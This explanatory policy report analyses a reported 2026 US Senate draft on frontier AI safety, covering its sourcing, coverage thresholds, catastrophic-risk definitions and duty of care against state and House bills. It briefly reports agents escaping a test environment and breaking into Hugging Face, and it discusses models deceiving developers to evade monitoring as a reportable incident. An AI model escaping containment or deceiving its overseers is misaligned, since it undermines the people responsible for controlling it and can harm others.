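# The 2026 Klobuchar–Cruz–Thune draft: Commerce Department powers to demand proof of AI safety and block unsafe models

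## What the three senators proposed and how it is known

In September 2026 three US senators, Democrat Amy Klobuchar and Republicans Ted Cruz and John Thune, were negotiating a bill on the worst dangers of the most advanced AI models. The bill would place a duty of care on the companies that train these models, legally requiring them to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm. The commerce secretary could ask a company for proof that it was meeting this duty and send government testers to check its products. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, though the company could challenge the decision in federal court. States could no longer enforce some of their own AI laws. Reuters reported most of these terms on September 11 in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026) and added the commerce secretary's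 role on September 14 in *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (Rozen, 2026). The senators had not published the bill's text.

The unpublished bill (the "Senate draft") concerns frontier models, which are among the most capable AI models of their time. Bills usually define them by the computing power used to train them. A developer is a company that trains a model, not one that only uses or resells it. Catastrophic risk is the danger that a model will cause mass harm, for example by helping someone make biological or nuclear weapons. Each bill defines this risk a little differently. The blocking power is the government's proposed power to stop the release of a model it judges unsafe. The government might do this by its own order, or it might have to ask a judge for an injunction, a court order that forbids or requires an act. Preemption is when federal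 law overrides state law.

### The senators, their committee and the Commerce Department

Thune, of South Dakota, was the Senate majority leader and had the main say over which bills reached the floor. Cruz, of Texas, chaired the Senate Commerce Committee. Klobuchar, of Minnesota, sat on that committee, and Rozen describes her as the top Democrat in the negotiations, though Maria Cantwell of Washington led the committee's Democratic minority. Cantwell had also "weighed in" on the legislation, according to Reuters.

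Axios' *Thune urges "light touch" on AI regulations* (2025) mentions an earlier bipartisan AI bill by Thune and Klobuchar. It also reports that in June 2025 Cruz was interested only in light-touch regulation, which makes his presence in talks about a power to stop releases the most surprising of the three. Thune knew the committee well. According to Kight's *Thune believes Trump is willing to listen on AI guardrails* (2026), he would have chaired it again if he had not become leader.

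The Commerce Committee has the main jurisdiction over AI in the Senate, so a bill like this one would normally start there. It would first go through a markup, a meeting where members amend the bill and vote on it before it can go to the full Senate. The committee also oversees the Commerce Department, which already employs its own AI testers.

Those testers work at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Biden administration set it up in late 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, within the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave the institute its present name and a mandate that leaned more toward industry standards, national security and American competitiveness. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* credits Lutnick with creating the center but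 doesn't mention the earlier institute.

CAISI examines frontier models with the developers that choose to take part. IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI* calls it the federal government's "voluntary testing ground" for developers. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as the companies that already work with it. No statute establishes CAISI, so it exists at the Commerce Department's discretion. A different bill, described in the Broadband Breakfast article, would write the center into law and give it $300 million over three years.

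The release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 in the summer of 2026 gives an idea of how this goes in practice. At the Trump administration's request, OpenAI first limited the models to a small group of government-approved partners for about two weeks, and CAISI used the time for additional safety tests. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, quote a White House official who denied having given OpenAI a "green light", on the ground that "no such permission is required or granted". They also record that CAISI's director, Chris Fall, left in July after three months in the job and that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head. So the office most likely to supply the government's testers under the Senate draft had, two months before the Reuters reports, neither a permanent director nor a law of its own. (Reuters speaks only of "government auditors" and does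 not assign them to CAISI.)

The White House was meanwhile preparing a voluntary framework, under President Trump's executive order of June 2026, for companies to give the government early access to new models. According to Reuters, the Senate draft would make part of this relationship mandatory. A company can now legally decline to show CAISI a model, but under the draft it would have to respond to the commerce secretary.

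### Who told Reuters what

Neither article quotes from a bill. Both attribute their claims to people involved in or close to the talks, and the sourcing varies by provision.

| Provision | Who would act | Reuters' sources | Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty of care | AI developers | Two Senate aides | September 11 |
| Designing products with the goal of preventing "catastrophic risks" | AI developers | One Senate aide | September 11 |
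| Requests for proof of reasonable steps | The commerce secretary | A Senate aide and a lobbyist familiar with the talks | September 14 |
| Sending auditors to test products | The commerce secretary | The same aide and lobbyist | September 14 |
| Blocking the release of certain unsafe models | "The U.S. government" | One Senate aide and a person familiar with the deliberations | September 11 |
| A role for federal courts when the government wants to block a release | Federal courts | A Senate aide and a lobbyist involved in the negotiations | September 11 |
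| Preemption of state laws on certain AI risks | Congress, through the bill | Two Senate aides; then a Senate aide and another lobbyist | September 11 and 14 |

One further claim, that the bill would reach only models with the most advanced capabilities, has no source beside it in either article.

The claims in the table come from at least four unnamed people, two aides and two lobbyists. Anonymous sources are ordinary in reporting on a bill under negotiation, and these people were probably well placed. Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, reported on September 10 that frontier labs and advocacy groups were already giving congressional staff comments on draft text, so a lobbyist in the talks could well have had the draft. But lobbyists and aides may each describe the version that their client or senator would like to see. The claims about preemption and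 the duty of care look best supported, since two aides confirmed both. The claim about the blocking power comes from one aide and one person whose position Reuters does not give, and Rozen adds that the negotiators were still discussing how much power the government would have.

Reuters reports that the commerce secretary could ask for proof of safety and send people to test models, but it gives the power to stop a release to "the U.S. government" without naming an official or agency. Commerce is the likeliest holder of that power, though nobody has reported this as a settled term of the September draft. The evidence comes from earlier in the summer. Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to ...*, a market-news item, relays a report by the Washington outlet Punchbowl that Anthropic had objected to giving the Commerce Department "an ongoing injunction power".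 If Punchbowl's sources were right, a July version of the bill did give Commerce the blocking power, and the word "injunction" suggests that the department would have gone to a judge. However, the item summarizes another outlet's anonymous sources and describes a text about six weeks older than the one Reuters heard about.

### What the senators themselves said

The three senators said much less on the record. Cruz confirmed the talks in a post on X and said the bill targets "catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats", which is narrower than the aides' description. Klobuchar told Reuters that the agreement she was seeking "includes requiring developers to work with government experts to verify and test models". Thune's spokesperson declined to comment to Reuters on the negotiations, but Thune told reporters on September 14 that Congress could put guardrails around the "more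 consequential threats" without harming the country's position in the AI race.

Thune went further in an interview with Axios on September 23. Kight reports that Thune's bill makes companies responsible for mitigating AI risks and requires them to report serious risks in frontier models, with plans to address them. This fits the duty of care reasonably well. None of the three senators mentioned a power to block releases or the preemption of state law in any of these statements. The public evidence for these two provisions, which have the largest consequences, comes entirely from anonymous sources.

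Thune's account also seems to conflict with Reuters' on whether testing is optional. Thune told Axios that the bill's language lets companies opt into testing before release, and that Democrats wanted it to be mandatory. The aide and lobbyist who spoke to Reuters said the secretary would send auditors to test products, which does not sound optional. Only the bill's text could settle why the accounts differ. Both could be accurate if the voluntary tests come before release and the auditors come later, or come only when a company's proof fails to satisfy the secretary. The text may have changed in the nine days between the articles. The two reporters may also have been hearing about different documents, because Kight writes of a bill that Thune and Klobuchar introduced "in past years" and had yet to reintroduce, and does not mention Cruz as a partner in it.

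Sources told Gold on September 10 that the senators might introduce the bill as early as the following week. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) noted on September 14 that no text had come out. The talks had stalled by September 29, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). No text, official summary or leak of the Senate draft appears to have surfaced between then and early December 2026.

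Two documents from October could be mistaken for the senators' draft. The leaked federal AI bill that Politico published on October 16 was Anthropic's own proposal, which the company had been circulating to lawmakers. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) examines it in detail. Cantwell released a separate framework on catastrophic AI risks the same month, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. These documents may show what people around the talks wanted, but they can't fill in the missing parts of the senators' draft, such as its thresholds, deadlines and penalties, or the meaning of "reasonable" in its duty of care, which Reuters tried to establish and could not.

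### Why it became urgent that month

In the week of September 7, Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon announced a decision to leave the company. According to Rozen, one reason Coxon gave was that the people building AI sincerely think it "could kill us all" before the end of the decade. According to LaCasse (2026), in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, Coxon was particularly worried about the race among AI companies to develop models that improve themselves. Others had given similar warnings before, but this one came from inside a leading developer and reached members of Congress just before they returned to Washington. It also came at the end of a summer of incidents that included OpenAI agents escaping a test environment and breaking into the AI platform Hugging Face.

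AI companies were also pressing Congress to act. On September 9 OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, called for mandatory national safety requirements and asked Congress to prefer "meaningful action over policy perfection". OpenAI emailed congressional offices the same day with a similar request. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, spoke with Thune by phone about Thune's bill before issuing a public warning that month. On September 14, AI-related stocks fell around the world after the heads of some of the largest AI companies called for slower development. Two days later the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and many other organizations told Senate leaders in a letter that the summer's incidents and whistleblower accounts demanded "a strong response" (ARI, 2026). The Senate expected to sit for three weeks and the House for one before the midterm elections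 on November 3, and Gold's sources considered the Klobuchar, Cruz and Thune bill the only one with a chance before 2027.

LaCasse overstates the case in writing that Coxon's resignation largely motivated the bill. The Semafor article LaCasse relies on describes a bill already "in-the-works" and says only that the warnings had jolted some lawmakers awake. Firmer evidence from July shows that negotiations began more than a month before Coxon resigned. *US AI bill on horizon with Senate leader as cosponsor* (Whitford, 2026) reports that Klobuchar announced at a July 30 hearing that she and Thune would advance a bill on AI risks "immediately" after the August recess. By then, Punchbowl's sources had described all three senators as close to proposing one.

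## Which developers, models and dangers would be covered

Reuters described the Senate draft's scope in one sentence. Rozen wrote on September 11 that the bill "would apply to AI models with the most advanced capabilities" and named Google, Anthropic and OpenAI among the US companies that have them. Rozen's September 14 follow-up named only Anthropic and OpenAI. Both lists are the reporter's description of the industry, so Google's absence from the second probably has no bearing on the bill's scope.

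"Most advanced capabilities" may only be shorthand for a threshold of computing power, rather than a test of what a model can do. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, used similar language about a House bill, the FRONTIER Act, saying in a statement carried by Capitol Releases that it focuses on "the largest developers and most advanced models". Coverage under that bill depends on computing power and money, not on a model's abilities.

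There is more evidence about which dangers would be covered, but accounts differ. Cruz spoke of biological or nuclear threats, while Klobuchar referred to "the greatest risks posed by AI models" without listing any. One of the Senate aides who spoke to Rozen also mentioned nuclear and biological weapons, but as examples of the risks on which states would lose the power to enforce their own laws. The duty of care might cover the same risks or a longer list.

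In a post that Rozen quoted, Cantwell said meaningful legislation would have experts check whether the most powerful models "could enable sophisticated cyberattacks" as well as help with weapons. Nobody has reported whether the three negotiators agreed to include cyberattacks. *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026), an October 7 press release from the Senate Commerce Committee's Democrats, later added to Cantwell's list chemical and radiological threats, loss of human control, AI that improves itself automatically, and agents that escape secure test environments.

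Whether the draft covers loss of control is the largest open question about its scope. Loss of control means a model acts outside the control of the people who built it or run it, without a terrorist or hacker directing it. Read literally, Cruz's phrase covers such a model only if biological or nuclear harm is involved. The aides' phrase, "catastrophic risks", is much broader. The summer's incidents were largely of this kind, and ARI complained in its letter to Senate leaders that companies had not been fully transparent about "loss-of-control incidents with unreleased models". The bill gained momentum from escaped agents, so it would be odd to leave them out, but Cruz, the only negotiator who named particular dangers on the record, did not mention them.

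### The definitions already in use

The senators could borrow definitions from existing state laws and federal proposals. California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). New York's governor signed the final version of the state's RAISE Act on March 27, but *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives its effective date as January 1, 2027, so it was not yet in force in early December 2026. In June, Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) finds that its frontier-model sections "borrow heavily" from the two state laws. On July 23, they and four cosponsors introduced the core of that draft as the FRONTIER Act, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*.

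This history explains why the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) matches the state laws almost word for word in places, including its definition of a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. A foundation model is one trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many different tasks. A specialized model, such as one that only designs proteins, would therefore probably fall outside all three texts however much computing power went into it, which is a noticeable gap if biological weapons are the main worry.

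An operation here is one piece of arithmetic, such as multiplying two numbers, and 10^26 is a 1 followed by 26 zeros. A chip performing a quadrillion (10^15) operations a second would need 10^11 seconds, or about 3,200 years, to complete 10^26 operations. Ten thousand such chips would need about 116 days. Engineers often estimate the computing power used in training as six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) times the number of tokens (the word fragments it learns from). For a model with 500 billion parameters and 33 trillion tokens, that is 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (3.3 × 10^13), or just under 10^26.

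The total includes the original training run and later fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of material), reinforcement learning and other substantial changes. None of the definitions mentions the computing power used to produce training data or run the finished model.

The texts also sort developers by size, because the heavier duties fall only on the larger ones. In California, anyone who trains or starts to train a frontier model is a "frontier developer", according to the copy of the law in AGORA, a database of AI legislation (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. New York originally defined large developers by computing power but switched to California's revenue figure in the March amendment, as Morrison Foerster's *New York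 Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* applies only to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York, and exempts academic research at the state's accredited colleges and universities.

The House bill defines three sizes of developer. A frontier developer has trained or begun training a frontier model, whatever its finances. A large frontier developer must also, over the preceding 36 months, have had more than $50 million in gross revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. For a very large frontier developer, the thresholds are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. Affiliates' revenue and spending count toward the totals, and the test is repeated on the first day of every month.

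These numbers changed considerably in seven weeks. The June draft set the line for large developers at $500 million in annual revenue, according to Broadband Breakfast. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the draft also had a revenue threshold for ordinary frontier developers. The July bill has no revenue threshold for them.

### What counts as a catastrophe

Under the FRONTIER Act, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk of a certain scale of harm. The developer's work on a frontier model, or its storage, use or release of one, must threaten to contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of these things:

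- It gives help that is not publicly available in developing or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon.
- Without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

The bill excludes risks from information that is available in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model, from lawful federal government activity, and from a combination of software to which the model did not materially contribute. It does not count a fall in share prices as property damage. The harm must also come from a "single incident", so a million small frauds would not qualify, even if they added up to a great deal of harm.

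California and New York use the same numbers and nearly the same list, but one difference matters for Cantwell's demand on cyberattacks. Their item on weapons requires "expert-level assistance" and does not mention cyber weapons, and they count a cyberattack only when the model carries it out without meaningful human oversight. If a criminal used a model to write malware and then launched the attack personally, the state definitions would probably not cover it, however large the damage, but the House definition would. If Cantwell prevailed, the senators would do better to copy the House wording than California's.

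All three texts cover loss of control, but only as a possible cause of mass harm. A model that escapes its test environment poses a catastrophic risk only if the escape could foreseeably contribute to more than 50 casualties or a billion dollars of damage. Lawmakers covered smaller escapes under a separate term, "critical safety incident", which developers have to report.

In the House bill, this term covers unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights (the parameters needed to run a copy) and their alteration or theft. It also covers actual harm from a catastrophic risk and loss of control of the model. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring is covered too, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

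California and New York list the same events, but they count a breach of the weights or a loss of control only if it leads to death or bodily injury. If an escape like the one that led to the Hugging Face break-in hurt nobody, it would probably still be a reportable loss of control under the House bill. In California it would have to qualify some other way, most likely as deception of the developer. So even if the senators included loss of control, whether the government heard about most cases would depend on whether their draft also required injury.

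### Computing power, revenue or capability

Most bills start with computing power when defining which models they cover, because a company can estimate it before training begins. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a 2025 bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, also uses it, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. But computing power is an indirect measure of danger, and the relationship between the two changes as training methods improve. A company can also train a small model on a large model's answers and get much of its ability with a fraction of the computation.

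California's legislators found in SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might one day pose significant catastrophic risk and need another law, but they left such models out. According to the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, amendments excluded models below the threshold and removed the attorney general's power to adjust by regulation which developers the law covers. Instead, the state's Department of Technology must recommend changes to the legislature every year, starting by January 1, 2027.

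Under the House bill, a new under secretary of commerce for AI security could raise the thresholds by regulation but not lower them. The same provision requires the official to set them at levels that cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk, taking into account advances in efficiency. If someone found a way to build a dangerous model with 10^25 operations, the official would be required to cover it but couldn't lower the threshold to do so, and Congress would have to pass another law.

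The revenue test spares start-ups and university groups the cost of compliance, and accountants can check it, but revenue is little guide to how dangerous a developer's models are. A research company with billions from investors and no product to sell would not count as a large developer in California or under the House bill, which requires a company to meet both the spending and revenue thresholds. California looks at revenue in the previous calendar year, so a fast-growing company that passes $500 million in February stays in the lighter category until January. The House bill's monthly check would move it up within weeks of passing that bill's thresholds.

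The third option is to test what a model can do. This is closest to the actual worry and to Reuters' wording, but none of these laws and bills uses it to decide who is covered. A company that is covered because of computing power and size must then set thresholds for judging whether its models have capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. Cantwell's framework would similarly give extra scrutiny to systems that "exhibit dangerous capabilities".

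If the Senate draft does rely on capability, its coverage would depend heavily on whether the standard is relative or absolute. "Most advanced" is relative, so a model that helps people make a pathogen would drop out of coverage once better models overtook it, even though it would be just as dangerous as before. A fixed standard, such as the ability to give a novice real help with a biological weapon, would avoid that problem but would cover more models every year.

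### Four developers put through the tests

Any plausible test would cover Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, so the choice of test matters for other developers. The figures below are invented, and the last column is based on a fixed standard of dangerous capability.

| Developer | Training operations | Revenue last year | California and New York | FRONTIER Act | Capability test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
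| Leading US lab | 5 × 10^26 | $20 billion | Large frontier developer | Very large frontier developer | Covered |
| Small firm with a very capable model | 4 × 10^25 | $30 million | Not covered | Not covered | Covered, once someone tests the model |
| Chinese lab that releases its weights | 2 × 10^26 | $400 million | Frontier developer, but not large | Large frontier developer | Covered if the model is dangerous enough |
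| Company that fine-tunes the Chinese model | 10^24 of its own | $2 billion | Probably not covered | Probably not covered | Covered if the tuned model is dangerous enough |

If the US lab took in $35 billion over three years and spent $60 billion on AI development, it would be far above every threshold, and small changes to the thresholds would not affect it.

The small firm is not covered by the state laws or the House bill because its model used less than half the threshold computing power, regardless of how good the model is. Had the firm used 2 × 10^26 operations, it would be a frontier developer under all of them, but its revenue would still be too low for the heavier duties to apply.

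With $400 million in revenue, the Chinese lab falls below California's threshold for large developers. The House bill also counts spending, and would treat the lab as large if it earned $700 million over three years and spent $3 billion on AI. Its location would not exempt it. The FRONTIER Act covers entities operating in "interstate or foreign commerce", which very likely includes a lab that lets American companies download its weights. New York's law would apply as soon as the model was operating in the state.

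Enforcement would be difficult because the lab may have no American offices or assets, and outsiders can only estimate how much computing power it used. An American cloud company that only hosts the downloaded model has not trained it, so the company is not a developer and has none of a developer's duties. Cantwell's framework proposes specialized standards for open-source models, but there is no report of anything similar in the Senate draft.

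The fine-tuning company is the hardest to classify. Its product is clearly a frontier model, since the original training run counts toward the total of 2.01 × 10^26 operations, but the company itself may not be a frontier developer. In California and New York the test is how much computing power "the person has used, or intends to use", and this company used about half a percent of the total. The House bill lacks that phrase, which gives a regulator slightly more room to argue that the whole total counts. Winning that argument would make little difference, because a company that spent, say, $150 million on AI over three years is far below the House bill's $1 billion threshold for large developers. If California won the same argument, the company's $2 billion in revenue would make it a large frontier developer, even if most of that money came from selling accounting software. A test of revenue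 alone, set at $500 million, would cover this company and the US lab but not the other two.

Only a capability test could cover all four, but it would be difficult to apply, as the small firm shows. Nobody knows what the firm's model can do until someone tests it, and the firm has no legal duty to test it or let the government test it until the law applies to the firm. The result also depends on which version the testers get, what tools they connect to it and how hard they try. Fine-tuning after release can change the result. In SB 53 the legislature told the Department of Technology to consider whether developers can tell before training or release that the law covers them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. A capability test does badly on the first two criteria, and outsiders can verify its result only if they have access to the model.

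The senators could partly solve this by using computing power to decide which models must be tested, and the test results to decide which of those face the strictest rules. That would fit Reuters' description and stay close to existing law. The small firm would still escape testing unless the bill also let the commerce secretary order a test of a model below the computing threshold when there was good reason to suspect it was dangerous.

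## The duty of care and the demand for proof

Rozen's first article describes the developers' duty of care as a duty to design products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, while the second describes it as a duty to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. A duty about design might end when a product is released. The word "products" might also exclude models that a company uses only internally, although some of the summer's incidents involved unreleased models. A duty to take reasonable steps would more naturally include monitoring a model after release, protecting its weights from theft and controlling what it does inside the company.

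Rozen could not determine what "reasonable" would mean, but the word has a long history in negligence law, and lawmakers have tried to adapt the idea to AI in several recent bills.

### What "reasonable" means in negligence law

Negligence law lets people recover money for injuries caused by someone else's carelessness. The injured person must prove that the defendant owed a duty of care, failed to meet it and so caused real damage. California's general rule makes people responsible for injuries that result from their "want of ordinary care or skill" in managing their property or person, as the California Senate Judiciary Committee restated in its analysis of a 2024 AI bill. Such rules already apply to AI developers. The Senate draft would add a federal duty and an official who could check compliance before anyone was hurt.

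No statute lists everything that ordinary care requires of a driver, a landlord or a chemical plant, so a judge or jury asks what a sensible person would have done in the same position, knowing what the defendant knew or should have known. American courts often explain this test with a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing*, a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor. Judge Learned Hand wrote that an owner is careless if B < P × L, where B is the burden of taking a precaution, P is the probability of an accident without it and L is the size of the loss.

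Suppose a filter that blocks questions about pathogens costs a developer $20 million a year, and an outbreak would do $100 billion in damage. If the filter lowers the yearly chance of an outbreak by one in 1,000, it prevents $100 million in expected harm, and leaving it out is careless. If it lowers the chance by only one in 10,000, it prevents $10 million, and the developer may reasonably do without it. The answer depends on how much the filter lowers the risk, which nobody has measured. Engineers can count crashes to estimate what better brakes are worth, but there is no comparable record of AI catastrophes.

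Courts also consider what others in the same business do, but common practice doesn't settle whether a company took enough care. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Hand's court held a tug owner liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few tug companies supplied radios at the time, but the court reasoned that the whole trade might have been too slow to adopt them. By the same logic, an AI developer could not defend itself just by showing that its rivals tested their models as little as it did.

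### Enforcement by an agency or by injured people

Suppose a terrorist uses a model to make a pathogen and thousands of people fall ill. The victims could sue the developer without an official's permission. They would have to show that the developer's carelessness caused the harm, and that the terrorist could not have got the same help from a textbook or another company's model. But their lawyers could demand the developer's internal emails and test results, and a jury that already knew the outcome would decide whether the developer had been careful enough.

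But the case could begin only after the outbreak, and the damages might exceed what the company could pay. A developer worth $200 billion could pay at most a fifth of $1 trillion in harm, so the threat of a lawsuit would give it too little reason to be careful.

The commerce secretary, by contrast, could ask for proof before a release, without waiting for a victim. The department could also publish rules in advance, and companies would learn more from those than from a series of jury verdicts. The main weakness is that the secretary might never ask for proof. The secretary works for the president, and Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) quotes a September post in which Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president.

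A March 2026 draft by Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, would impose a duty of care on AI developers and let injured people sue. It is much broader than the draft Reuters described, and the U.S. Senate copy also has sections on an Energy Department testbed for new materials, federal "grand challenges" and research security. In October, a House Democrat released another draft that would make it easier for people harmed by emerging AI systems to sue developers, according to Law360.

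Nobody has reported that the Klobuchar, Cruz and Thune draft includes a right to sue. Without one, victims could still sue under state negligence law, unless the bill's preemption clause displaced that too. Whether victims can sue matters more for compensation than for prevention, since a penalty paid to the Treasury does not compensate the people who fell ill.

### The bill that the draft builds on

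Aides told Roll Call in September that the unreleased bill builds on one that Thune and Klobuchar had moved out of committee in the previous Congress. Thune introduced that bill, S. 3312, in November 2023 as the *Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act of 2023*. The Commerce Committee approved an amended version on July 31, 2024. Cantwell, then the committee's chair, reported it to the full Senate on December 18, with the year in its title changed to 2024, sixteen days before that Congress ended. Its eight sponsors, four from each party, did not include Cruz.

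The committee's text, which the U.S. Congress published, sorts AI systems by what people use them for and has no threshold for computing power. Its strictest rules concern "critical-impact" systems, which make decisions, or help or replace the people who make them, in one of these areas:

- collecting or analyzing biometric data, such as face scans, without a person's consent
- directly managing critical infrastructure, such as the power grid or water supply
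- criminal justice work by governments and their contractors

The use must also pose a significant risk to safety or violate constitutional rights. Systems used only by the Defense Department or an intelligence agency are exempt.

Most of the duties fall on the deployer, the company that operates a system for itself or others, or substantially modifies it. If a power company retrained a model on its own data to run its substations, the power company would be the deployer. If it bought a finished system and left it unchanged, the deployer would probably be the seller. A developer that supplied only the underlying model would have to give the deployer the information it needed to comply, including an overview of the training data, the model's size and architecture, and its known or reasonably foreseeable risks.

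These definitions are a poor fit for catastrophic risk. A chatbot that helped a terrorist grow a pathogen would not be a critical-impact system, because that use is not on the list. Neither would a model that escaped from its developer's test environment. If Reuters is right about the new draft, the senators must have replaced the definitions. "Builds on" more likely refers to the procedure, in which companies assess their own systems and answer to the commerce secretary.

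A company must first assess the risks of a critical-impact system at least 30 days before deploying it, and must update the assessment at least every two years. The assessment describes the system's capabilities, its expected costs and benefits, and how the company tests it and prioritizes its risks. The company then has 90 days to send the secretary a report. If it finished the assessment exactly 30 days before launch, it could file the report 60 days after launch.

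The secretary may then ask for "additional or clarifying information". This is the bill's closest provision to the power that Rozen's sources described, but it has two large gaps. A company may withhold trade secrets and confidential business information, which could easily include details of its safeguards and test results. It also no longer has to answer questions on a topic once Commerce, another agency or a suitable private standards body issues a standard on that topic.

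After that, companies would certify that their own systems met Commerce's testing standards. The department would write these with advice from a committee of up to 15 people from companies, universities, consumer groups and elsewhere. It would have a year to prepare a plan, and a standard could not normally take effect until 180 days after it came out. If Commerce took the full year, companies would have about 18 months before the first standard applied. Here "reasonable care" applies to the certificate. A company may not certify a system if reasonable care would have shown it that the certificate was false or misleading in an important way.

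MeriTalk reported in 2023 that Thune and Klobuchar preferred self-certification to licensing because they expected it to create fewer government bottlenecks and allow more innovation. In its *FLI Recommendations for the AI Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act of 2023*, the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group concerned with AI risk, called the bill the most comprehensive framework for high-risk AI yet introduced in Congress, but criticized several shortcomings.

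S. 3312 gives the secretary only narrow power to stop a deployment. The bill bars the secretary from keeping a system off the market because of anything in the company's report or its answers to follow-up questions. If the secretary finds that a system breaks the certification rules, the secretary first orders the company to fix it, and the company has ten days to report what it has done. If the fix is not good enough, the secretary can impose a penalty of up to the greater of $300,000 or twice the product's value, and the attorney general can ask a federal court for an injunction.

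The secretary can ban a deployment without going to court only after deciding that the company intentionally broke the law. So a company that meets the standards and openly reports a dangerous system faces less risk of such a ban than one that deliberately fails to report a safe system. The Senate draft's reported power to block unsafe models would change this by making danger itself a ground for stopping a release.

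### Reasonable care in California and audits in the House

California's SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), comes closer to what Reuters described. It would have required developers to take reasonable care not to produce models that pose an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. The legislature passed it in late August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29 (CalMatters, *SB 1047*, 2024).

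The duty begins before training. A developer must protect the model against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down promptly and write a safety protocol that describes its tests and the conditions for a shutdown. Before releasing the model, or using it for anything beyond training and testing, the developer must assess whether it could cause critical harm and put safeguards in place. It must also record its tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. If an unreasonable risk remains, the developer must not use or release the model.

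The bill lists four considerations for judging whether a developer took reasonable care:

- the quality of its safety protocol
- how faithfully it followed the protocol
- how the protocol and its use compare with those of developers with similarly powerful models
- how rigorously it investigated, documented and managed the risks

These considerations are "relevant but not conclusive". A court can therefore treat the comparison with other developers much as the tugboat case treated custom, as evidence it may reject if the whole industry has been careless. The list still leaves hard cases, such as a developer that writes a good protocol and follows it exactly but skips a test that its main rival runs and that would have found the problem. The first two considerations would favor the developer and the comparison with its rival would not, and the bill doesn't say how to weigh them.

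In his veto message, Newsom agreed that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, as the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee later recalled. Exactly a year after the veto, the state enacted SB 53, which requires large developers to assess catastrophic risks and publish safety frameworks and transparency reports, according to AGORA. California thus moved from asking whether a developer was careful enough to asking it to explain what it does. The Senate draft would bring back the question of whether a developer is careful enough, this time at the federal level.

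The FRONTIER Act belongs largely to the disclosure tradition, but it goes further for the biggest companies. The U.S. House bill would require a large frontier developer to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The new under secretary of commerce for AI security would set minimum requirements for these frameworks. Every year an outside auditor would check whether the company had substantially followed its own framework. The auditor could not have a financial interest in the company, and its pay could not depend on the result. A company with an undemanding framework could still pass this audit easily, as long as the framework met the federal minimum.

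Very large developers would also have to hire an independent verification organization, a private body that is licensed by Commerce and must be independent of the AI industry. It would judge whether the framework and the company's other precautions are good enough and, at least every six months, report to the company and the under secretary at the same time. Its assessments would include models that the company uses only internally.

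The House bill also defines an acceptable level of catastrophic risk. A company has reached it if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh the remaining risk, taking into account how likely and how large each is. This is more lenient than Hand's formula. Suppose a model will bring $300 billion in benefits and carries an expected catastrophic loss of $50 billion, and a $10 million safeguard would cut that loss in half. Under Hand's formula, leaving out the safeguard is careless because it costs far less than the $25 billion in expected harm it would prevent. The House definition would still allow the model without the safeguard, because the benefits exceed the $50 billion expected loss. If the senators used this definition for "reasonable", the law could allow more useful models to pose greater risks.

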